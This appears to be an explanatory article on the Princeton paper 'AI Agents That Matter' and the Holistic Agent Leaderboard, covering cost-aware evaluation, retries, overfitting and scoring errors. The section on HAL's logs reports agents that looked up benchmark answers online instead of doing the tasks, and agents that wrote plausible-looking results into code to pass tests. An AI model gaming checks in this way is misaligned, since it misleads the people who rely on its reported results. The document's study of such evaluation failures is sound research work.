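# "AI Agents That Matter" and the case for measuring AI agents by cost as well as accuracy

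## Why accuracy alone misleads: the HumanEval experiment

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) is a paper by Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl, Zachary Siegel, Nitya Nadgir and Arvind Narayanan, all at Princeton University, about how researchers test AI agents. It is best known for recommending that anyone who reports an agent's accuracy also report what the agent cost to run, because a developer can often raise accuracy by spending more.

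In this literature, an agent is a system in which a language model takes repeated actions to complete a task, often with tools such as a web browser or a command line. For example, a program that writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again is an agent. "AI Agents That Matter" treats the term as a matter of degree, and a chatbot that answers one question and stops barely qualifies. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries. Two agents can share a model and differ only in their scaffolds. Researchers compare agents by running them on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

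Companies that host language models charge for each token (a unit of text about the size of a short word) that a model reads or writes. Every extra step an agent takes therefore adds to the inference cost, the expense of using a trained model rather than training it. This cost can be large for an agent. The developers of SWE-Agent, an early coding agent, capped each attempt at a single task at $4, enough at the time for hundreds of thousands of tokens.

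The finding behind the recommendation first appeared on 30 April 2024, in a post in the *AI evaluation* section of Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI Snake Oil. The full paper followed on 2 July. By then, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reported in *New paper*, plots of accuracy against cost had become increasingly common in agent research. A revised version, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), *AI Agents That Matter*, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in May 2025. It kept the same measurements but interpreted them more carefully. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* had already proposed in 2018 that AI advances be judged by performance and cost together, and it counted data, expert knowledge and human oversight among the costs. The Princeton group added an experiment showing that ignoring cost had misled a research community.

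### Buying accuracy with retries

A language model picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but even at a temperature of zero, the commercial models of 2024 did not always give the same answer twice. So a model that fails a task on one attempt may succeed on the next. If the developer has a way to check answers, such as running code against tests, the agent can keep trying until an answer passes.

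If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the attempts are independent and the checker never errs, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a problem one time in five will solve it 67% of the time with five attempts and almost 99% of the time with twenty, even though the model itself has not improved. Real benchmarks mix easy problems with hard ones on which *p* is close to zero, so accuracy rises more slowly, but it can keep rising over a very large number of attempts.

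Kapoor and colleagues' most striking example is AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming that DeepMind described in 2022. Its accuracy was close to 0% without retries, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. The scoring was generous, since a problem counted as solved if any of the system's ten best answers was right. Even without a way to check answers, a developer can ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer, which has raised scores on tests of mathematics, chess and general knowledge.

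A leaderboard that ranks agents by accuracy alone can't show whether a new scaffold scores higher because it contains a good idea or because it calls the model more often. Kapoor and colleagues call retrying a "scientifically meaningless" way to improve accuracy, and conclude that researchers must control for cost even if they care only about which designs are clever.

### What the group ran

HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short programming problems in Python. Each problem describes a function, usually with a few examples of correct inputs and outputs. An agent may run its code against these example tests any number of times. Its final answer counts as correct only if it passes a separate set of evaluation tests, which the agent does not see. Three of the original problems had no example tests, so "AI Agents That Matter" used a version in which other researchers had added them.

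In April 2024 several agents with elaborate scaffolds held high scores on this benchmark. The group re-ran three whose code was public:

- **Reflexion** writes a solution, tests it and, if it fails, has the model write a reflection on what went wrong before the next attempt.
- **LDB** splits the work between two models. The first writes the code; the second debugs it by following its execution step by step, for up to ten rounds.
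- **LATS** treats the work as a search through a tree of possible solutions. It branches three ways at each step, runs for up to eight rounds, and has the model write tests and reflections along the way.

"AI Agents That Matter" compares these agents with plain GPT-4, which gets one attempt, and with three baselines of its own that don't plan, reflect or debug. *Retry* asks GPT-4 for a solution at temperature zero and runs the example tests. If any test fails, it asks again, up to five attempts in all, and it submits the first solution that passes. *Warming* does the same but raises the temperature from zero on the first attempt to 0.3 on the second and third and 0.5 on the last two, because a second attempt at temperature zero will often repeat the first mistake. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, a higher temperature can lower the accuracy of a single attempt and still raise the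 chance that one of many attempts succeeds. *Escalation* starts with a small, cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and moves to a more expensive one only when the example tests fail, first to GPT-3.5, then to Llama-3 70B and finally to GPT-4.

The group ran every agent five times on all 164 problems. The table gives each agent's mean accuracy, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets, and the mean cost of one run at April 2024 prices.

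| Agent | Accuracy (%) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0 (82.3–91.5) | $134.50 |
| LDB (GPT-4 writes and debugs) | 93.3 (92.1–94.5) | $6.36 |
| LDB (GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 91.0 (89.0–92.1) | $2.19 |
| LDB (GPT-3.5 writes and debugs) | 80.2 (78.7–82.9) | $0.63 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8 (86.0–90.9) | $3.90 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2 (92.1–93.9) | $2.45 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0 (91.4–92.7) | $2.51 |
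| Plain GPT-4 | 89.6 (87.8–90.9) | $1.93 |
| Escalation | 85.0 (84.1–85.4) | $0.27 |
| Plain GPT-3.5 | 73.9 (72.0–76.2) | $0.05 |

Warming matched the accuracy of the best elaborate agents at a lower cost. It scored 93.2% and LDB with GPT-4 scored 93.3%, a difference of less than one problem, but LDB cost 2.6 times as much. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored five points lower, which on average was worse than a single call to GPT-4. Warming is cheap because it makes extra calls only when the first attempt fails. Most first attempts pass, so the extra calls added just $0.52 to the cost of plain GPT-4 and solved about six more problems.

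None of the papers that introduced the three agents had reported running costs as a headline figure. Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton also knew of no paper that had compared a new scaffold on HumanEval with baselines this simple. Many researchers had credited planning, reflection and debugging with the gains on this benchmark, but the Princeton group concluded that whether these techniques were responsible was still an open question for code generation.

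### The accuracy–cost frontier

To make such comparisons systematic, the group plotted each agent as a point, with cost on one axis and accuracy on the other. An agent is dominated when another option is at least as accurate and no more expensive, and better on one of the two. Reflexion is dominated by warming, which is both cheaper and more accurate. The options that nothing dominates make up the accuracy–cost frontier, which economists would call a Pareto frontier. (The costs are in dollars, rather than in computation or model size, because a dollar figure is what someone choosing a product needs.)

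A user can also combine any two agents by sending each problem to one or the other at random. Changing the odds can produce any average cost and accuracy on the straight line between the two agents. The frontier therefore never curves inward, and an agent below one of these lines is dominated by a mixture even if no single agent dominates it.

Plain GPT-4, which makes one call per problem, is dominated by a mix of warming and escalation, although no single agent in the table is both cheaper and more accurate. If a user sends 76% of problems to warming and the remaining 24% to escalation, the expected cost is 0.76 × $2.45 + 0.24 × $0.27, or about $1.93, the same as plain GPT-4. The expected accuracy is 0.76 × 93.2 + 0.24 × 85.0, or about 91.2%, against 89.6% for plain GPT-4, so someone with $1.93 to spend on HumanEval would do better with the mix.

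Only plain GPT-3.5, escalation, warming and, strictly on the averages, LDB with GPT-4 in both roles remain on the frontier. This LDB agent is a tenth of a percentage point more accurate than warming and costs $3.91 more, but the accuracy difference is far smaller than the run-to-run variation of both agents.

### How well the result holds up

The Princeton group's summary is too hard on LDB. The group says Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, which is true of LDB with GPT-4 in both roles but not with GPT-3.5 as the debugger. The GPT-3.5 version cost $2.19, about a tenth less than warming, and scored 91.0%. It is also the fairer version to judge, because LDB's own developers had tested it. They had never tried GPT-4 as the debugger, and the Princeton group put that $6.36 version together itself. No single agent in the table dominates the cheaper LDB, but a mixture does. Using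 warming on 88% of problems and escalation on the rest also costs $2.19 and scores about 92.2%. The verdict against LDB therefore still holds, but the mixture beats it by only about two problems in 164.

Margins of that size call for caution because plain GPT-4 left only about 17 problems unsolved, and a scaffold could improve only on those. Five runs on the same problems show how much an agent varies from one run to the next, but not how it would perform on other problems of the same kind. With a sample of 164 problems, the standard error for that broader estimate is about two points at this level of accuracy (somewhat less when comparing two agents on the same problems), so the experiment could hardly have detected a modest benefit from debugging or reflection. Its cost figures are much more reliable, since sampling error cannot explain a 55-fold difference.

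"AI Agents That Matter" also repeated the experiment with the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the newest models' training data might have included HumanEval's problems. The pattern was much the same for warming, which scored 90.6% for $3.88, and LDB with GPT-4, which scored 91.2% for $9.31. LATS with GPT-4 scored 83.5% for $360. Escalation now beat plain GPT-4 without a mixture, scoring 87.6% for $0.42 against 86.5% for $2.94. The cheaper LDB again fell below the line between warming and escalation.

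HumanEval was also easy, even in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues allowed that planning and debugging might be useful on harder tasks, such as those in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults. On a short function, a fresh attempt costs little and is likely to succeed. On a task that takes hundreds of steps, starting again throws away a lot of work, so an agent that can find its own mistake may well be cheaper, though the HumanEval experiment did not test this.

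### When the checker is wrong

All three baselines depend on the example tests to show when an answer has failed and another attempt is needed. Many tasks offer no such signal. Example tests are also incomplete. In the main experiment, escalation scored below plain GPT-4, even though GPT-4 was its last resort, because it submitted some solutions from the cheaper models that passed the example tests but failed the evaluation tests.

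Three of the same researchers studied this weakness a few months later. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines what happens when a checker sometimes accepts a wrong answer, a false positive. Suppose each of a weaker model's attempts at a problem has a 20% chance of being right and passing, and a 5% chance of being wrong but passing. Then 80% of the answers that pass are right. More attempts make it more likely that an answer passes, but they don't change that 80%. However large its budget, the weaker model can't match a stronger model that gets the problem right more than 80% of the time on its first attempt.

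To measure the effect, the researchers drew at least 200 solutions per problem from each model. They ran HumanEval's ordinary tests, then checked the solutions that passed against a much larger set of hidden tests from an extended version called HumanEval+. Weaker models had higher rates of false positives, solutions that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, even with unlimited retries. In one typical false positive, code meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers. The ordinary tests missed this error because their lists contained only whole numbers.

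They then penalized errors. A correct answer earned one point, no answer earned nothing, and a wrong answer that passed the checker lost a set number of points. With a penalty of four, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though attempts were free. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. This happens because the easy problems pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go to the hard ones, where an answer that passes is more likely to be wrong. For some models, including the Code Llama family, false positives built up slowly enough that many more attempts could be worthwhile. Where the checker is exact, as with software that verifies mathematical proofs, the ceiling disappears.

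Stroebl and colleagues write that these results "weaken support" for earlier claims that resampling is an effective way to raise accuracy, and they list their own *AI Agents That Matter* among the papers affected. This concession concerns retrying as a way to get work done. It arguably strengthens the argument about leaderboards, because some of the accuracy gained by retrying comes from wrong answers that a benchmark's tests fail to catch. But it also exposes a gap in the frontier, whose cost axis includes what the model provider charges but not the losses a faulty program causes the person who relies on it. For a security-critical program, those losses could be far larger than the provider's charges.

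### Reasoning models

In September 2024, between the two versions of the paper, OpenAI released o1, the first of the so-called reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful outcomes, to make o1 better at this kind of reasoning. In the July 2024 version, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that there was a "lack of evidence" that planning, reflection and similar techniques were responsible for gains in performance. In the 2025 version, they softened this to a "lack of clarity" and added o1 as a counterexample. They cite experiments by the research group Epoch AI in which o1 outperformed GPT-4o even when GPT-4o could retry and reflect, and even after adjusting for inference compute, the amount of computation each model used to answer.

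GPT-4o did not catch up with o1 even with enough retries to match o1's compute, so o1's advantage did not come only from doing more work per question. Training had changed what the model could do with a given amount of computation. Higher scores alone could not have shown this, because a sceptic could have dismissed reasoning models as another way to raise accuracy by using more tokens.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) later gave a rough estimate of the size of the change. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much computation in its initial training to match o1. Epoch AI calls such estimates highly uncertain, partly because reasoning models also think for longer when they answer. It tried to separate the two effects in two of Anthropic's Claude models, and found that the training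 and the longer thinking contributed about equally.

Spending therefore still matters with these models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows that o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition rises steadily as it uses more computation to answer, so any single score for o1 depends on how much computation it was allowed. *OpenAI o1 Results*, from ARC Prize, the organisation behind a well-known series of reasoning puzzles, reaches the same conclusion the Princeton group drew from HumanEval: once systems can vary how much computation they put into an answer, a comparison between them has to include efficiency.

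## Who a benchmark is for, and how agents overfit to it

The best unit for measuring efficiency depends on who will use the result. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish model evaluation, which helps researchers learn which changes in training or design improve models, from downstream evaluation, which helps a developer choose a system for a product. They think much of the confusion about how to count cost arises because people often mix up the two.

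Dollars are an awkward unit for researchers because prices change. In April 2024, OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and $10 for the newest one. Large firms also have economies of scale, so a low price may reflect the size of the company more than the quality of its model. Researchers therefore usually compare models by their number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or by the amount of computation used to train them. If two models used the same amount of training computation and one scores higher, the difference probably comes from its design or its data. Buyers do want to know about falling prices and economies of scale, because both affect how much they pay.

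The HumanEval experiment doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it uses dollar costs to answer a researcher's question, whether debugging and reflection help. "AI Agents That Matter" defends this choice on the grounds that nearly all the money went on calls to GPT-4, so the cost ratios between agents would barely change if GPT-4's price did. This is true of LATS and warming, but not of escalation, which mixes models from different companies and is on the frontier partly because of Llama-3's price in April 2024.

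Measuring cost in something other than dollars can badly mislead buyers. When Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x22B in April 2024, it published a chart comparing models by their active parameters, which are the ones a model uses on any given token. Mixtral models use only some of their parameters on each token, so Mixtral 8x7B looked about as cheap as Meta's Llama 2 13B. In June 2024 Anyscale, a company that hosted both, charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that Mistral chose the measure because it made its own models look better compared with models that use every parameter on every token.

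Because prices change, "AI Agents That Matter" says that anyone who publishes a downstream evaluation should give the number of input and output tokens as well as the dollar cost, so that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices. The researchers built a small web page that does this for the HumanEval results.

### NovelQA and the price of one question

Token counts can't help if a benchmark uses an agent differently from the way customers would. *NovelQA* (2024) tests long-context models, which can take in very long texts, with questions about novels that average more than 200,000 tokens. The model receives each novel once and answers all the questions about it together. The benchmark has about 2,300 questions on 88 novels, or roughly 26 per novel.

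The main alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software splits the novel into passages and gives the model only those that seem relevant to the question. Kapoor and colleagues compared the two approaches using GPT-4. In the retrieval version, the model received ten passages of 1,000 characters for each question.

| | Retrieval | Novel in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.89% | 67.81% |
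| Cost of the whole benchmark | $52.80 | $99.80 |
| Cost of one question about a new novel | $0.051 | $1.115 |

Retrieval costs about half as much as giving the model the whole novel on the benchmark, but 22 times less for a single question. The benchmark spreads the cost of reading a novel over all the questions about it, whereas a customer who asks one question at a time pays for the whole text with each one.

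The 22-fold figure understates the cost gap when there is more than one question about the same novel. More than half of retrieval's $0.051 pays for indexing the novel, which happens only once. A second question costs about $0.022 with retrieval and $1.115 with the long-context approach, about 50 times as much. The group estimates that putting all 2,300 questions separately to the long-context version would have cost about $2,590.

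These figures come from a single run, and GPT-4 may not have read all the novels in full. If it cost the same $10 per million tokens as in the HumanEval experiment, $1.115 would have bought about 111,000 tokens, roughly half the average length of the texts. Providers have since introduced discounts for text that a model has just processed, which narrows the gap for someone asking several questions in a row. But a developer building a chatbot for readers could not have learned any of this from the leaderboard. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that NovelQA's creators never claimed it suited that purpose, but complain that buyers consult such leaderboards anyway.

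### Paying once to save on every question

An agent's total cost also depends on how often it runs. Developers pay a fixed cost once, while they tune the agent, and a variable cost for each run. Kapoor and colleagues used HotPotQA, a benchmark of questions that require information from more than one Wikipedia article, to test whether spending more on tuning could lower the cost of each run.

"AI Agents That Matter" modifies DSPy, a framework that builds an agent's prompts automatically and can insert up to eight worked examples into each one. The examples raise accuracy, but they also add to the cost of every question because the model has to read them each time. The modified version looks for prompts that are both accurate and short by varying the number and choice of examples, the temperature and the formatting instructions, which the paper calls joint optimisation. The researchers tuned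 the agents on 100 questions and tested them five times on 200 others, counting a success when an agent retrieved every document that the benchmark lists as necessary.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Variable cost per 100 questions | Fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, DSPy examples | 47.0% | $0.384 | $0.029 |
| GPT-3.5, DSPy random search | 49.5% | $0.376 | $2.696 |
| GPT-3.5, joint optimisation | 50.9% | $0.174 | $2.714 |
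| Llama-3 70B, DSPy examples | 62.2% | $0.661 | $0.028 |
| Llama-3 70B, DSPy random search | 61.7% | $0.643 | $4.820 |
| Llama-3 70B, joint optimisation | 60.1% | $0.374 | $3.844 |
| Llama-3 70B, formatting instructions only | 52.7% | $0.111 | none |

Joint optimisation cut the variable cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and by 41% with Llama-3 70B, at similar accuracy. (With 200 test questions the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the small differences in accuracy within each model mean little.)

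With GPT-3.5, joint optimisation costs $2.685 more up front than DSPy's basic method of choosing examples but saves $0.0021 per question, so it pays for itself after about 1,280 questions (2.685 ÷ 0.0021). Against random search, in which DSPy tries many sets of examples and keeps the most accurate, it pays for itself after nine questions, because random search also has a large fixed cost. These figures exclude labour. Adding $50 of an engineer's time would raise the break-even point by nearly 24,000 questions, which is a lot for an internal tool but very little for a product that answers millions.

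A buyer free to change models could have done better than any of the GPT-3.5 agents. Llama-3 70B, with only formatting instructions added, was more accurate than the optimised GPT-3.5 agent, cost about a third less per question and needed no search. Tuning an agent for cost can be wasted effort if its owner hasn't first compared models.

### What a benchmark should hold back

None of these comparisons accounts for overfitting, in which an agent can score well on a benchmark's tasks in ways that don't carry over to other tasks. Many agent benchmarks contain only a few hundred tasks, so a lookup table that pairs each task with its answer could in principle score 100% on many of them while being useless for anything else.

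Researchers already worry about contamination, where test questions turn up in a model's training data. Kapoor and colleagues consider overfitting by agents a much more serious problem, because a developer can write knowledge of the test directly into the scaffold. This can happen without any dishonesty, since someone who keeps adjusting a prompt until the score goes up will probably fit it to those particular tasks.

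The usual protection against overfitting is a held-out set, test material that agent developers don't see. Its contents should depend on what a high score is supposed to mean. "AI Agents That Matter" describes four levels of generality and argues that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out material should differ from the published tasks.

| Level | What a high score should mean | What to hold out | Benchmarks that comply |
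|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | The agent can do one kind of task under fixed conditions, such as US grade-school mathematics problems | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
| Task-specific | It can do one task even when conditions change, such as booking a flight after the website's layout changes | Examples unlike the published ones | 4 of 10 |
| Domain-general | It can do any task in a domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
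| Fully general | It can work across domains | Whole domains | 0 of 3 |

"AI Agents That Matter" found that only eight of the 33 benchmarks had an appropriate held-out set. Another 17 had no held-out set and no stated plan for one, although the developers of two of these, MINT and τ-bench, intended to add new tasks. The remaining eight had held-out sets of the wrong kind. For example, ALFWorld, which simulates household chores, tests agents in rooms they have not encountered, but on the same six types of chore.

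The survey required some guesswork because many developers never said how general an agent their benchmark was for. ALFWorld would have passed if it had been classed as task-specific. The 17 benchmarks with nothing held out would fail however they were classed, because every level of generality requires holding something out.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark developers should prevent shortcuts, because designing one test that resists them is much easier than inspecting every agent.

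### SteP on WebArena

The main example in *AI Agents That Matter* is WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites, including Reddit and the software-development site GitLab. *WebArena* (2023) gives realism and reproducibility as its goals. Its developers used copies for reproducibility, because live sites change unpredictably and block automated visitors. This keeps scores comparable over time, but an agent never has to cope with a redesigned page. The benchmark also has no held-out tasks.

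In mid-2024 an agent called SteP led the WebArena leaderboard with a score of 35.8%, more than double that of the best agent in the original WebArena paper and over ten points ahead of its nearest rival. *SteP* (Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent, which runs on GPT-4 Turbo and has a library of 14 policies, each a prompt with instructions for one kind of subtask. One policy can call another, so the agent can break a long task into parts as it goes. The developers designed the policies by grouping similar types of task from the benchmark itself.

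Some of the resulting instructions are very specific. To find a Reddit user's profile, the agent adds "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. This will stop working if the site reorganises its addresses. Small risks like this add up over a long task. If each policy works 98% of the time, a task that needs 20 of them will succeed only 67% of the time. Other instructions are narrower still. The map policy has a special procedure for searches that mention Carnegie Mellon University, because the benchmark's map can't interpret the abbreviation "CMU". The policy for shopping orders includes something close to an entry in a lookup table, telling the agent that it can't change a delivery address and should answer "N/A" if asked to.

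Sodhi and colleagues had a different goal from WebArena's developers, as Kapoor and colleagues accept. They wanted a good way to combine procedures for tasks known in advance, a sensible goal for a company with a fixed set of tasks to automate. They listed the hand-written policies as a limitation. They also ran a control that put the instructions into one long prompt instead of separate policies. The separate policies solved 33% of the tasks, compared with 23% for the long prompt, and used fewer than half as many tokens per successful task. So combining policies seems to have helped, beyond the benefit of their knowledge of the tasks, though they capped the long prompt at 8,000 tokens, which may have forced them to leave out some instructions.

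SteP also did well on a simpler set of web tasks and on a simulated airline website. Its developers wrote new policies for the simpler web tasks, so that result shows that the method can work in a new setting once somebody has written instructions for that setting. It doesn't show how well the WebArena version would work on unfamiliar sites. Kapoor and colleagues expect its accuracy there to be "drastically lower", which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

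Agents can score high on WebArena without such policies. *AgentOccam* (2024) describes a web agent that beat SteP by 9.8 points a few months later, mainly by simplifying how the model sees a page and what actions it can take. The agent used no extra modules or worked examples. But WebArena has no held-out tasks, so nobody can tell from its scores how much of that lead would carry over to other websites.

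### Scores that nobody could reproduce

SteP's score had other problems. Its developers left out eight of the 812 tasks, for reasons that Kapoor and colleagues could not establish. In the developers' logs, the scorer also marked some failures as successes. In one case, the agent tried to post a question in a forum about Pittsburgh but gave up when the site temporarily blocked it for posting too often. WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often a user can post, so an agent's result on one task can depend on which tasks it attempted just before. The limit affected 30 of the 129 Reddit tasks in SteP's evaluation but only two in the WebArena developers' own, which makes the two evaluations' scores hard to compare.

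On HumanEval, LATS's developers dropped four problems and ran only some of the evaluation tests, which by itself raised the score by about three points. They reported 94.4%, higher than the Princeton group got in any of its five runs. Reflexion's developers dropped three problems without reporting it.

LDB's developers, by contrast, understated the baseline. Their paper reported 75.0% for plain GPT-4, more than ten points below what the Princeton group measured with either version of the model. LDB's reported score of 89.6% therefore suggested that debugging added almost 15 points, but the gain was 1.4 points when the Princeton group measured both LDB and plain GPT-4.

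Repeated runs would help expose such discrepancies, but agents are expensive to test. SWE-bench has more than 2,000 tasks, so a single evaluation of SWE-Agent at its limit of $4 per task could cost over $8,000. This is probably one reason papers on agents rarely include error bars. Kapoor and colleagues blame most of the failures on the lack of standard evaluation software, since developers who must write their own scoring code will make different choices and mistakes.

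Researchers have kept finding scoring errors since then. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which Kapoor co-wrote, assessed ten popular benchmarks and found shortcomings in how all ten report results. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of those tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scorer accepted an empty response as a correct refusal. The paper also found that WebArena overstates agents' performance by 5.2%.

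Benchmark errors can also lower agents' scores. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reports faulty answers, ambiguous instructions or scoring problems in about 134 WebArena tasks, enough to hold scores to around 80%. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the failures of agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a 165-task subset and found that the scorer had understated success rates by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points, often because a correct answer was in the wrong format. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) likewise found that five of 23 supposed failures on WebArena were successes. Because both audits checked only failures, their corrections could only raise scores, and they don't show whether WebArena is too harsh overall.

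A newer release, WebArena-Verified, has audited tasks and more consistent scoring, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). These changes should reduce scoring errors, but they probably won't reduce overfitting much because the release keeps the original setting.

### Leaving out human help

Benchmarks may also underrate agents by making them work alone. In practice, people correct an agent, answer its questions or approve its more consequential actions. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment by Quan Shi and colleagues in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success rate on difficult programming problems from 0% to over 86%. The experiment covered only 15 problems, chosen because no model had solved them, so the 0% baseline was a result of the selection. Still, testing GPT-4 alone would not have shown that it could solve most of these problems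 with a few hints.

Tests that involve people are expensive, and the results depend on how skilled those people are. The time people spend working with an agent is also part of its cost. An agent that uses ten cents' worth of tokens and ten minutes of a programmer's time would look cheap on a plot of accuracy against the provider's charges, because the plot would leave out the programmer's time, which is most of the expense.

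## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: the norm applied at scale

The Princeton group had blamed many evaluation failures on a lack of standard software, and it later wrote some. In October 2025, with collaborators from Stanford, Berkeley, Ohio State and elsewhere, it published a paper on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public website that compares agents by accuracy and cost. The final version, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), reports 21,730 rollouts, each one agent's attempt at one task. The rollouts covered nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service, and cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each on average.

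To use HAL's software, a developer wraps an agent in a short Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. The software can give each task its own virtual machine and run hundreds at once. A logging tool called Weave records every call to a model, the tokens it used and the task it belonged to. HAL calculates costs by multiplying the token counts by the provider's prices. The paper uses prices from 24 September 2025, but visitors to the website can enter newer ones to see how the costs change.

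The researchers could not hold everything constant. The hosting company Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so results from before and after the switch come from two different models. Some agents hit a provider's limit on requests without reporting the error, and the benchmark counted the failure as a wrong answer. Most results come from a single run because repeats would have cost too much.

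### Few agents reach the frontier

The most expensive run was on the accuracy–cost frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks, and on average fewer than a third of the models were on it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose tokens cost less than a hundredth as much as those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, was on the frontier in seven benchmarks, GPT-5 in four and DeepSeek R1 in none. But a cheap enough agent can be on the frontier while failing most of its tasks, because HAL's frontier starts at zero cost and zero accuracy to reflect that a buyer can always choose not to use an agent.

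The frontier also depends on whether usage is measured in tokens or dollars. Opus 4.1 was on the frontier of accuracy and tokens in three of the eight benchmarks where the group ran it, but on the dollar frontier in only one. It cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5. Counting tokens removes the effect of price changes, such as OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of its o3 model, but it ignores the fact that a large model uses more computation per token than a small one.

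Higher reasoning effort did not reliably improve accuracy. The researchers ran four models at a lower and a higher setting in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The abstract's phrase "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs" overstates this result, because the 21 include ties. On a benchmark of 50 tasks, the standard error of a single score is about seven points, so many of these comparisons could have gone the other way on a second run. For the Claude models, the higher setting allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, which is little for an agent that may use hundreds of thousands of tokens on a task. The comparison is weak evidence that more reasoning lowers accuracy, but it is a good reason to test a higher setting before paying for it.

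The choice of scaffold had a large effect on cost. In Online Mind2Web, agents carry out 300 tasks on live websites. GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold scored 42.3% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold scored 40.0% for $1,577, over nine times as much. These two agents differ in model as well as scaffold, but HAL also ran the other two combinations.

| | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
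| GPT-5 | 42.3% for $171 | 32% for $736 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37% for $246 | 40.0% for $1,577 |

Switching from SeeAct to Browser-Use multiplied the cost by 4.3 with GPT-5 and by 6.4 with Sonnet 4. Switching from GPT-5 to Sonnet 4 multiplied it by only 1.4 with SeeAct and 2.1 with Browser-Use, so most of the ninefold gap comes from the scaffold. GPT-5 was ten points more accurate with SeeAct, while Sonnet 4 was three points more accurate with Browser-Use.

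Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard has a starker example on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems. OpenAI's o3 with a tool-using scaffold and its smaller o4-mini with a much simpler scaffold both score 9.2%, but the o3 agent costs $111.11 and the o4-mini agent costs $1.74.

### What the logs revealed

The researchers also searched the agents' logs with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to find specified kinds of behaviour. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, an agent found the benchmark's answers online instead of doing the research. Some of the answers were on Hugging Face, which hosts datasets. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, some agents wrote plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass the tests. The researchers checked samples of the flagged logs by hand but did not measure how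 many cases Docent missed, so the true numbers may be higher.

The logs from τ-bench's airline tasks showed that one scaffold's results were invalid because some of the worked examples it gives the model were taken from the test itself. The scaffold came from the benchmark's official repository. The group had already spent about $1,000 on runs with it and discarded them all. A plot of accuracy against cost would not have revealed the problem.

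Logs can also show differences between failures that earn the same score. An agent that declines to answer gets zero, and so does one that leaks a user's credit card number while attempting the task. Kapoor and colleagues found agents making similar mistakes, such as booking a flight with the wrong card.

The group later found leaks in a scaffold of its own. *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a companion website, describes three ways HAL's general-purpose scaffold let agents reach the answers to GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant. The folder that held each task's input also held its answer, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and agents could browse to copies of the answers online. The group has fixed all three, but the three highest GAIA scores on HAL come from this scaffold, so they may include answers that agents looked up.

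*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), an audit of all nine HAL benchmarks, found that contamination was possible in many places but confirmed it in fewer. Contamination has had a large effect elsewhere. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the evaluation company Scale AI found models' performance fell by about 15% when their access to Hugging Face was blocked.

### The CORE-Bench reversal

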